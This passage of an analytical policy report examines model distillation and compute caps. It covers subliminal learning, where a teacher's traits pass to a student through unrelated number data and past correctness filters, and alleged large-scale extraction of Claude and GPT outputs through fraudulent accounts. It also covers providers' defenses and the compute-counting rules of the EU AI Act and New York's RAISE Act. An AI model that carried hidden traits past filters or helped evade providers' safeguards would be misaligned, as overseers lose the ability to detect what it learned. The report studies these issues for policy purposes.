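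The published loops are also far smaller than these ten runs. Assuming answers average 1,000 tokens, one round of R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter model takes roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used to pre-train it. Even if the cap counted the compute behind both a model's starting weights and its training data, a hundred such rounds would add very little to the total. The cap therefore doesn't constrain loops of this size, and their only limits are the ones found in experiments. Nobody has published a chain of runs near 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is unknown whether more compute per round would delay the plateau.

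### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can only remove what it can detect. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiments. A prompt tells the teacher that it is obsessed with, for example, cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. The student trains only on these numbers, but when later asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It did not appear when the teacher and student had different base models.

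A short calculation suggests why a shared base matters. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the base model's by a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix that says how the outputs on the number sequences respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base's by JΔ. If the student starts from the same base and takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ. The part of this movement that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

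Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The argument fails if the two models start from different bases. Even with the same base, one step toward the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait.

According to the 2026 paper, the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily test that explanation on the GPT models.

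In a continued chain, teacher and student always share a base, so an unwanted trait might survive filters that only check whether answers are correct. This gives regulators a reason to ask where a model's training data came from, even if the data look harmless. It is a weaker reason to add up compute across the chain, because teachers in the experiments passed on preferences and similar traits, and the results do not show that a student can learn to repair software from a list of numbers.

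## Alleged copying of American models by Chinese developers

In 2026 American AI companies and US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of training models on the outputs of Claude, GPT and other American models without permission. US export controls limit these developers' access to advanced chips, so, like developers under a compute cap, they can query a stronger model much more easily than they can train one. The accusers have published fairly detailed claims about who queried the American models, but much less about what the Chinese models gained.

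### The accusations

The most specific figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which alleges that three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Skills the developer targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording answers on politically sensitive subjects |
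| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

About 99% of the exchanges therefore came from the two companies that Anthropic says were seeking agentic skill. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other firms' observations. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic says that when it released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

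In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. In a letter to two US senators, which Reuters saw, Anthropic claimed that the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February. According to Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying "to free-ride on the capabilities" of American developers. The News also reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation.

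The US government's fullest statement is a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

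Some details in the advisory don't fit together. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 is still too recent for the stated period. Their list of 18 teachers for Moonshot includes one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. These errors make the advisory a poor guide to which teacher contributed to which student, though they don't refute the main accusation.

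### The replies

The Chinese government denies wrongdoing and defends distillation as a method. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked any evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). After the September advisory, the ministry called the claims groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" against any attempt to suppress Chinese companies (Associated Press, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions.

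Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the architecture and not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

The charge of a double standard has some basis. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese models. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly". xAI has also accused Chinese developers of distillation, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the House committee. But the Chinese models Nvidia used have open weights, which anyone may download. Lambert objects to how some Chinese developers got access, which he would call abuse or jailbreaking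 instead of distillation.

Chinese researchers have also described the practice themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one paper from 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had them translated, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In another, from February 2026, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several programming agents, then trained a smaller model on them. These papers show that Chinese groups train on the outputs of American models, including for agentic tasks, but not that Moonshot or MiniMax did so on the scale Anthropic alleges.

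### From exchanges to tokens

The size of the alleged training data depends on what Anthropic counts as an exchange. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That assumption is reasonable if an exchange is a long answer with its reasoning. But an agent sends a new request at every turn, and SWE-Gym's recorded runs averaged about 19,000 tokens over 19 turns. If an exchange is a single turn, 1,000 tokens is a better guess.

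| Developer | At 1,000 tokens per exchange | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 29 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |

The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" fits the first column better, though they may not have chosen it that carefully.

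For comparison, SERA's 25,224 coding runs contained at most 0.8 billion tokens, and the 800,000 samples used to train DeepSeek's distilled models contained 4.3 billion. Lambert puts the fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an open model he helped build at Ai2, at 20 billion tokens and thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable. So even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba would each have collected enough to fine-tune a model thoroughly.

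These totals are estimates of what passed between the companies, probably much more than any student model trained on. Lambert writes that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, and that developers may use many tokens to obtain a few good ones. Filtering would remove more. The totals also rest on Anthropic's own counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US policy organisation SCSP, labels these counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

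Whatever the true figure, the compute needed is modest. Training the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student on 400 billion tokens would take 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 3% of its pre-training compute. Generating the tokens with its 100-billion-parameter teacher would take another 8 × 10²² FLOP, but the student's developer would not have to run that on its own chips. Lambert describes this as the main attraction for Chinese companies, because they have money but not enough GPUs, and paying for another company's model is in effect a way to buy compute.

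### Central or marginal

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. They add that it shortens development and cuts costs, and that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The inference from scale is weak. A company that queries Claude 13 million times evidently expects to benefit, but the number of queries doesn't show how much its model improved.

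Lambert thinks the effect is real but smaller than the accusations imply. He calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next model, and doubts that distillation is a crucial factor even for Moonshot and MiniMax. He argues that outputs from a given teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers don't understand well, so a developer has to do real research to use them. He also argues that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's text can't replace them.

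Lambert is probably right about DeepSeek, though the small number of exchanges doesn't settle it, since a thousand examples greatly improved the model behind s1. That model had not yet been trained to reason at length, whereas DeepSeek already had R1 and so had much less to gain from another model's reasoning. Lambert's point about reinforcement learning is less convincing, because a teacher can help with that stage too, without the student imitating its text. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, which would supply rewards for a student's own attempts. It also says distillers collect tasks for reinforcement learning.

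The closest experimental evidence on agentic skill is SERA, whose student model doubled its score on software repair after training on far less data than MiniMax allegedly collected. But the student was a fairly weak agent before that training, and it gained nothing when the data left out its teacher's reasoning. The value of 13 million exchanges with Claude would therefore depend heavily on how much of Claude's reasoning MiniMax obtained, which Anthropic doesn't report.

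Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. According to Reuters, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, said in July that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to help create it, and the September advisory repeats the claim. China's Commerce Ministry replied that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. Fable 5 was available before restrictions on it took effect, which eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates to 12 June, and K3 came out on 16 July. About a month is too short to pre-train a model of K3's size on new data, but it is more than enough to fine-tune one. If K3 has 50 billion active parameters (an assumption), training it on 10 billion tokens would take 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about two hours on 1,000 H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed. The timing therefore rules out Fable 5 as the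 source of K3's basic abilities, but leaves open whether Moonshot used it for fine-tuning.

K3 also ranked above Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that compares models. Arena's chief executive told The Information that K3 challenges the view that Chinese models advance simply by distillation. But a student model can outscore its teacher on some tests. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was ahead of the larger Claude Opus for a time. He says this was partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from Opus.

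### The open-model lag

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. SCSP reports scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for K3, the largest open model. Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 5-point difference corresponds to a lag of roughly four months.

The lag doesn't measure how much distillation contributed, because it also depends on everything else that affects either side, including chips, architecture, published research and when companies choose to release their models. Lambert adds that Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

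The timing of the alleged campaigns doesn't match the changes in the gap either. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart, the Chinese frontier was about 26 points behind the American one in September 2023 and only 3 points behind in January 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", near the end of that period. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the campaigns were allegedly under way. This doesn't show that distillation failed, because the gap might have grown more without it. Measuring its contribution would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and only the accused companies could do that with their own models.

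### Defenses and their effects

American providers defend against copying by hiding most or all of a model's reasoning, watching for accounts that act in coordination, verifying customers more strictly and sharing warnings with one another. Hiding the reasoning should matter most, given the SERA result. Google's Gemini once showed its reasoning, which let the s1 group collect its thousand traces. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing it for fear of distillation.

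The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful to them. Anthropic is working on a similar measure, which it says should not affect legitimate customers. But a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would pay for worse answers without knowing it.

Anthropic's stronger defenses had poor early results. The campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began two months after Anthropic announced them and was larger than the three earlier campaigns combined. Better monitoring may have revealed more of the activity, but evidently didn't prevent it.

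There are signs of a greater effect since then. Z.AI had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers took effect on 19 November and could push the release into 2027. The claim about safeguards comes from one unnamed source, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the new limits. Z.AI's progress had not stopped, however. In the same week it released GLM-5.4, which uses an existing model with 750 billion parameters and which the company says matches models three or four times larger.

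Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defenses against distillation slow post-training and so delay intermediate releases, whereas limits on computing power mostly affect the large pre-training runs behind a new flagship model. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expects that ending distillation completely would be only a temporary setback. He thinks it would hurt independent developers most, because the large Chinese technology companies have valuable data of their own.

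### Attribution when the developer denies having a teacher

To add Fable 5's training compute to K3's total, a regulator would have to establish that Moonshot trained on Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic's logs can show at most that Moonshot collected those outputs, and Moonshot holds the training data. The evidence against MiniMax is stronger because Anthropic could match the timing of the queries to MiniMax's product plans, but it doesn't show how many of the answers MiniMax used.

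A finished model offers little proof that its developer copied another model. In January, users noticed that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes this as a signal of training on Anthropic's data. It may be, but the web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and a developer can train a model on it unintentionally. DeepSeek says that OpenAI answers got into V3's training text this way.

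Inspecting the training data would help more, if the developer allowed it, but even then the link to a teacher may be indirect. Lambert describes a developer who uses GPT to create examples, trains a small model on them to convert PDF files into clean text, and then trains a new model on that text. He asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT. A definition of distillation that included such models would cover a large part of the industry, but excluding them would let a developer hide a teacher behind an intermediate model.

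Even if a developer admitted copying, a regulator could not calculate how much compute to attribute to its model without help from Anthropic and OpenAI, which haven't published the training compute of the models in question. As competitors of the accused companies, they would benefit from reporting a high figure. Attributing all of the original model's training compute to the copy would also add as much to DeepSeek's total for 150,000 exchanges as to MiniMax's for 13 million, if both had used the same version of Claude. A rule that applied only above some number of exchanges would avoid this and would suit what monitoring can detect, but it would miss a developer who needed only the 25,224 runs that SERA used.

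The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. If the regulator must prove that a model was trained on another model's outputs, the developer can protect itself by keeping no records. Even honest developers would be unable to prove that theirs was not, because so much web text now comes from models. A more workable rule would require developers to record where their training data came from and penalise gaps in those records, but enforcing it would depend on the developer's own government admitting inspectors.

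No such arrangement exists between the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions, which do not require a compute total or China's consent. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment, according to The Straits Times. Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data.

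## How the EU AI Act counts teacher compute

As the European Commission interprets the AI Act, a developer checking a student against the Act's compute thresholds must count the compute a teacher used to generate the student's training data, unless the data are public. The developer does not count the compute used to train the teacher. The Act's thresholds are not caps, but if a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP used the same counting rules, almost all the students whose compute can be estimated would fit under it.

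### What the two thresholds trigger

The European Commission set the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The Act itself gives no compute figure and defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the rough test in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model meets this definition if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. However, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is excluded, and a model below the threshold still qualifies if it proves unusually general. The Commission had first proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions.

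A developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the information for other companies must cover the provenance of the training data, which a regulator would need to identify a student's teacher. But developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, and many of the open students described earlier would fall under this exemption if their licences qualify.

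The Act sets the upper threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore to pose systemic risk. The resulting duties, which include evaluating the model and protecting it against theft, also apply to open-source models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Developers plan their use of compute in advance, so they can learn this before training begins. A developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence.

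These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

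### Two definitions of training compute

In paragraph 118 of the guidelines, the Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model. (Cross-references elsewhere in the document point to paragraph 115 for these definitions, three too low.)

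A developer therefore has to calculate two totals. The total it compares with 10²³ FLOP includes only the student's training, because generating trajectories with the teacher doesn't update the student's parameters. The total it compares with 10²⁵ FLOP can also include the teacher's inference.

The Commission approved this text on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. These later dates are probably a mistake rather than evidence of a revision, because Mayer Brown gives the same lower threshold and the European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered the July 2025 version in May 2026. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the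 European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Paragraphs 119 to 122

The counting rules are based on recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's binding articles. The recital includes any compute that a developer spends on making a model more capable before releasing it, and gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. From this, the Commission derives the general rule in paragraph 119 that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The next three paragraphs apply the rule to particular cases.

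| What the compute was used for | Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP? | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the student's parameters | Yes | 119 |
| Generating synthetic data that are not public, including discarded samples | Yes | 120 |
| Training weights that the student inherits from another model | Yes | 121 |
| Generating synthetic data that are public | No | 122 |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No | 122 |
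| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No | 122 |
| Evaluating the model or searching it for weaknesses | No | 122 |
| Research that helped only through what people learned from it | No | 122 |

If a developer trains on only some of the samples it generates, the compute for the discarded ones still counts, because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Failed experiments in generating synthetic data do not count if the developer discards all the results. The invented student's developer could therefore leave out a million runs generated with a badly written prompt if it threw them all away, but would have to count the whole million if it kept ten for training.

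The "parent model" in paragraph 122 is the teacher. The exclusion also covers self-distillation, where the parent and the model in question are the same. In a chain of runs, a developer could leave out the training compute of every earlier model that passed on its output but not its weights.

On its own, the general rule in paragraph 119 would seem to include the teacher's training, which clearly contributes to what the student can do. The Commission gives no reason for excluding it. The Commission apparently took the opposite view in its draft, since Casper and colleagues cite the draft to support their own proposal to count teacher models. It may have changed its mind because a developer seldom knows how much compute another company used to train a closed model, and because full attribution would count one teacher's training many times over. The Commission also says the list of exclusions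 may change as technology evolves.

### A law firm's opposite reading

The law firm DLA Piper interprets the guidelines differently, writing in its summary that the compute used to create a model must be taken into account for its distilled and quantised versions. (Quantisation stores each parameter with less precision to reduce the computing resources needed to run the model.) This contradicts paragraph 122 on distillation, which explicitly excludes the parent model's training. DLA Piper is right about quantisation, because a quantised model inherits the original's weights and paragraph 121 counts the compute used to produce them. The firm may have applied the rule for inherited weights to both methods, or kept the draft's position on distillation.

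Paragraph 122 should decide the matter because it is the more specific rule, although paragraph 23 offers some support for DLA Piper's reading. In paragraph 23, the Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It then defines "model" broadly, so that anything a developer does to its own model after the large pre-training run is part of the same model. If a company's small student were a later stage of its large teacher, the teacher's compute would count towards the student's total. But under the same paragraph, a student with its own large pre-training run has its own starting point. If the broad definition overrode the exclusion, the exclusion would also cover little when a company distils its own models, as Alibaba did to make the smaller Qwen3 models.

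Under the rule for inherited weights, students that are otherwise alike can still have different compute totals. Suppose a developer makes a student by removing most of the teacher's parameters and training the rest to imitate the original. The student inherits weights, so on a plain reading of paragraph 121 its total includes the teacher's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times the upper threshold. A second student that starts from random parameters might learn just as much from the same teacher, but its total would include none of the teacher's training compute.

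### The invented student's total

The hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student learned from 100,000 trajectories, chosen from a million that its teacher wrote. The Commission's two definitions give almost the same result:

| Computation | FLOP | Counted toward 10²³ | Counted toward 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Training it on the selected trajectories | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | Yes | Yes |
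| Generating the 100,000 selected trajectories | 4 × 10²⁰ | No | Yes |
| Generating the 900,000 discarded ones | 3.6 × 10²¹ | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | No |
| Total | | 2.700 × 10²⁴ | 2.704 × 10²⁴ |

The student is a general-purpose model, with 27 times the compute of the lower threshold and about a quarter of the compute that would create a presumption of systemic risk. Counting the discarded trajectories makes the generation compute ten times larger but changes neither result. Developers that must notify the Commission report their total to two significant figures, and at that precision the student's total is 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with or without the discarded trajectories. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which for this student is about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 200 times the generation compute.

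To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the student would need another 7.3 × 10²⁴. Its teacher has 100 billion active parameters and uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so if generation had to make up the whole difference, the teacher would have to write

(7.3 × 10²⁴) / (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 36 trillion tokens

That is 1,800 times as much as it wrote for the student, and about as much text as Alibaba used to pre-train each Qwen3 model. The figure falls if the student also trains on more of the text, or if the teacher is larger:

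| Teacher's active parameters | Share of the tokens the student trains on | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | One tenth | 33 trillion |
| 100 billion | All | 19 trillion |
| 500 billion | One tenth | 7 trillion |

Even the last figure is about ten times the highest estimate for the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Generation compute will therefore rarely change a model's status if the teacher only generates fine-tuning data.

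Counting the teacher's inference compute can matter if a student is already close to the threshold. A model whose own training took 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross it if generating data added another quarter, the proportion Epoch AI estimated for Microsoft's phi-4. It can also matter if the teacher supplies probabilities throughout pre-training, as in Apple's experiments. The guidelines do not mention that case, but the general rule in paragraph 119 seems to cover the teacher's inference. The hypothetical student would stay under the threshold with its 100-billion-parameter teacher, but a teacher with 500 billion active parameters would bring its total to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would then have to meet the duties for systemic risk because of the compute used to run its teacher, although the much larger amount used to train that teacher still would not count.

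### Publishing the trajectories

The Commission says it exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. This makes sense for a developer that collects web pages, some of which a model wrote, or that downloads a dataset such as OpenThoughts3. It makes less sense for a developer that generated the data itself and knows how much compute that took. As worded, the exemption covers both cases, and the Commission doesn't say who must publish the data or when.

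For the invented student, publishing the trajectories would reduce the total from 2.704 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 2.700 × 10²⁴, and both figures are below the 10²⁵ threshold. Publication matters more when the teacher generates more data. Suppose the teacher writes 40 trillion tokens and the student trains on the best 2 trillion, in addition to its ordinary pre-training. Generation takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the extra training 3.6 × 10²³. The total is then 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the data stay private, and the law presumes systemic risk. Publishing the data would reduce the total to 3.1 × 10²⁴ without changing the student's parameters.

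Publishing only the selected 2 trillion tokens might not be enough, since the other 38 trillion would remain private. But paragraph 120 counts generation compute only when a model trains on non-public data, and the published tokens would be the only teacher data this student trained on. A developer might still accept the extra duties rather than give its competitors such valuable data.

Publishing the training data also helps a regulator, because outsiders can examine what the student learned from. However, the exemption for public data would work against the purpose of a compute cap. Once an above-cap teacher's agent runs are public, any developer can train on them without counting the compute that produced them.

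### Tracing generation compute

Developers objected to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data at all. An unsigned response to the Commission's 2025 consultation, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, is in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. It argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data that end up in the final mixture for a large pre-training run. It says that a developer is unlikely to use a whole synthetic dataset, and that isolating the compute behind the portion used is technically infeasible.

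A large developer may have dozens of synthetic datasets, written by different models over several years and then filtered, reworded and mixed with ordinary text. Paragraph 120 of the guidelines deals with part of this problem by having the developer count the compute for the whole batch, so it doesn't need to isolate the portion it used. But this can overstate the total when a developer takes a small sample from a huge dataset, and the guidelines have no rule for dividing a batch's compute among several models that use it.

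Tracing is harder still when the teacher belongs to another company, because the student's developer doesn't know how many parameters the teacher uses for each token. For fine-tuning data, a rough guess at that number is usually good enough. If the hypothetical student's teacher had a trillion active parameters instead of 100 billion, generating its 20 billion tokens would take 4 × 10²² FLOP, about 1.5% of the student's total and well within the permitted error of 30%. The developer does need to know how many tokens it received, including those it discarded, but it should be able to find this in its bills or logs.

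The best reason to count generation compute is that developers can substitute it for training compute. A developer that uses a lot of inference to produce better data may need less training to reach the same capability, so a rule that ignored inference would give it an incentive to shift compute from training to inference. Self-distillation with very large amounts of inference is the extreme case. Counting only the compute used to generate the selected samples would leave the same incentive, because a developer can improve its data by generating more samples and keeping a smaller share of them. Recital 111 also names synthetic data generation, so the Commission could hardly have excluded it altogether.

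### Students built on another developer's model

DeepSeek, the s1 group and Ai2 all started from models that Alibaba had pre-trained. Paragraph 121 counts the compute used to produce such inherited weights, but a separate rule determines whether a company that modifies a model has any duties. The Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute (paragraph 63).

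Distillation by fine-tuning uses far less compute than this threshold. For SERA, a third of the base model's compute is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 2,000 times what the fine-tuning used. The fine-tuning of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student also falls far below the threshold. Neither Ai2 nor DeepSeek would therefore have become the provider of the model it fine-tuned, although both greatly improved their models' scores. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and calls it primarily forward-looking.

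The one-third figure is only an indication of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. DLA Piper reports seeing fine-tuning on modest data quickly make a material difference to capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute, and thinks a significant change could come well before that threshold. The s1 and LIMO experiments support this. The Commission is less flexible in its answers to common questions, where it says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

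The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the upper threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another continues its training with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the second company has used less than a third of the original compute, and the first has not trained anything above the threshold. By the indicative criterion, neither has to notify the Commission. The draft included a rule that added the two amounts together. *Key concerns* asked the Commission to remove it because a tiny modification could push a model over the threshold. The final section on modifiers omits the rule.

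### Designation by capability

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts, which has 60 members according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* lists parameter count, dataset size, training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles among the criteria.

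Designation suits distilled models better than any way of counting compute, because the Commission can assess what the student can do without identifying its teacher or deciding how much of its skill came from the teacher. A developer would therefore gain nothing by keeping no records of its training data.

There is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model this way. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises more recent guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those aren't enough. The office may therefore have persuaded a developer to take precautions without a designation.

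A designation can also come late. A developer has duties as soon as its model crosses the compute threshold, but if the Commission designates the model instead, those duties start only when it informs the developer. By then, a student with open weights may have been available to download for months. The compute threshold only creates a presumption, so in principle a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk class even without a designation. But when the Commission issued the guidelines, it had not adopted benchmarks for identifying such models, so a developer below the threshold had no comparable test that would require it to notify the Commission.

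The standard for designation rises as the frontier advances, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time and says explicitly that it does not mean a fixed level of capabilities. Designation is therefore a poor support for a compute cap. A student could match the frontier model of a year earlier, with whatever dangers that model posed, and still be too far behind the current frontier for the Commission to designate it. Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American model by roughly four months on Epoch AI's index, would be a borderline case.

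## New York's clause on distilled models

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill that classified a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if its own training had cost enough. The clause did not add the teacher's compute to the student's total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 contains no rule on distillation.

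### The statutory definition

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also included any model distilled from such a model, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

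Much of this wording is open to argument. Behavior cloning on a teacher's trajectories is plainly supervised learning, but a lawyer could argue that on-policy distillation is reinforcement learning, because the student trains on its own attempts. A lawyer could also defend a developer that used a stronger model only to grade answers, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek did with Claude.

The clause does not specify how to measure whether one model is "larger" than another. Qwen3-235B has seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but fewer of them are active on each token. If size means training compute, SERA's teacher was probably smaller than its student. Training a very large model on Claude's answers might not count as distillation under the clause, which requires the student to be smaller than the teacher.

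The Act provides no test for "similar" and doesn't specify how far a student can fall short of its teacher and still qualify. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher in competition mathematics but not on hard science questions. A coding student might match its teacher at repairing software and be far behind at everything else. The Act leaves unclear whether such a student is similar.

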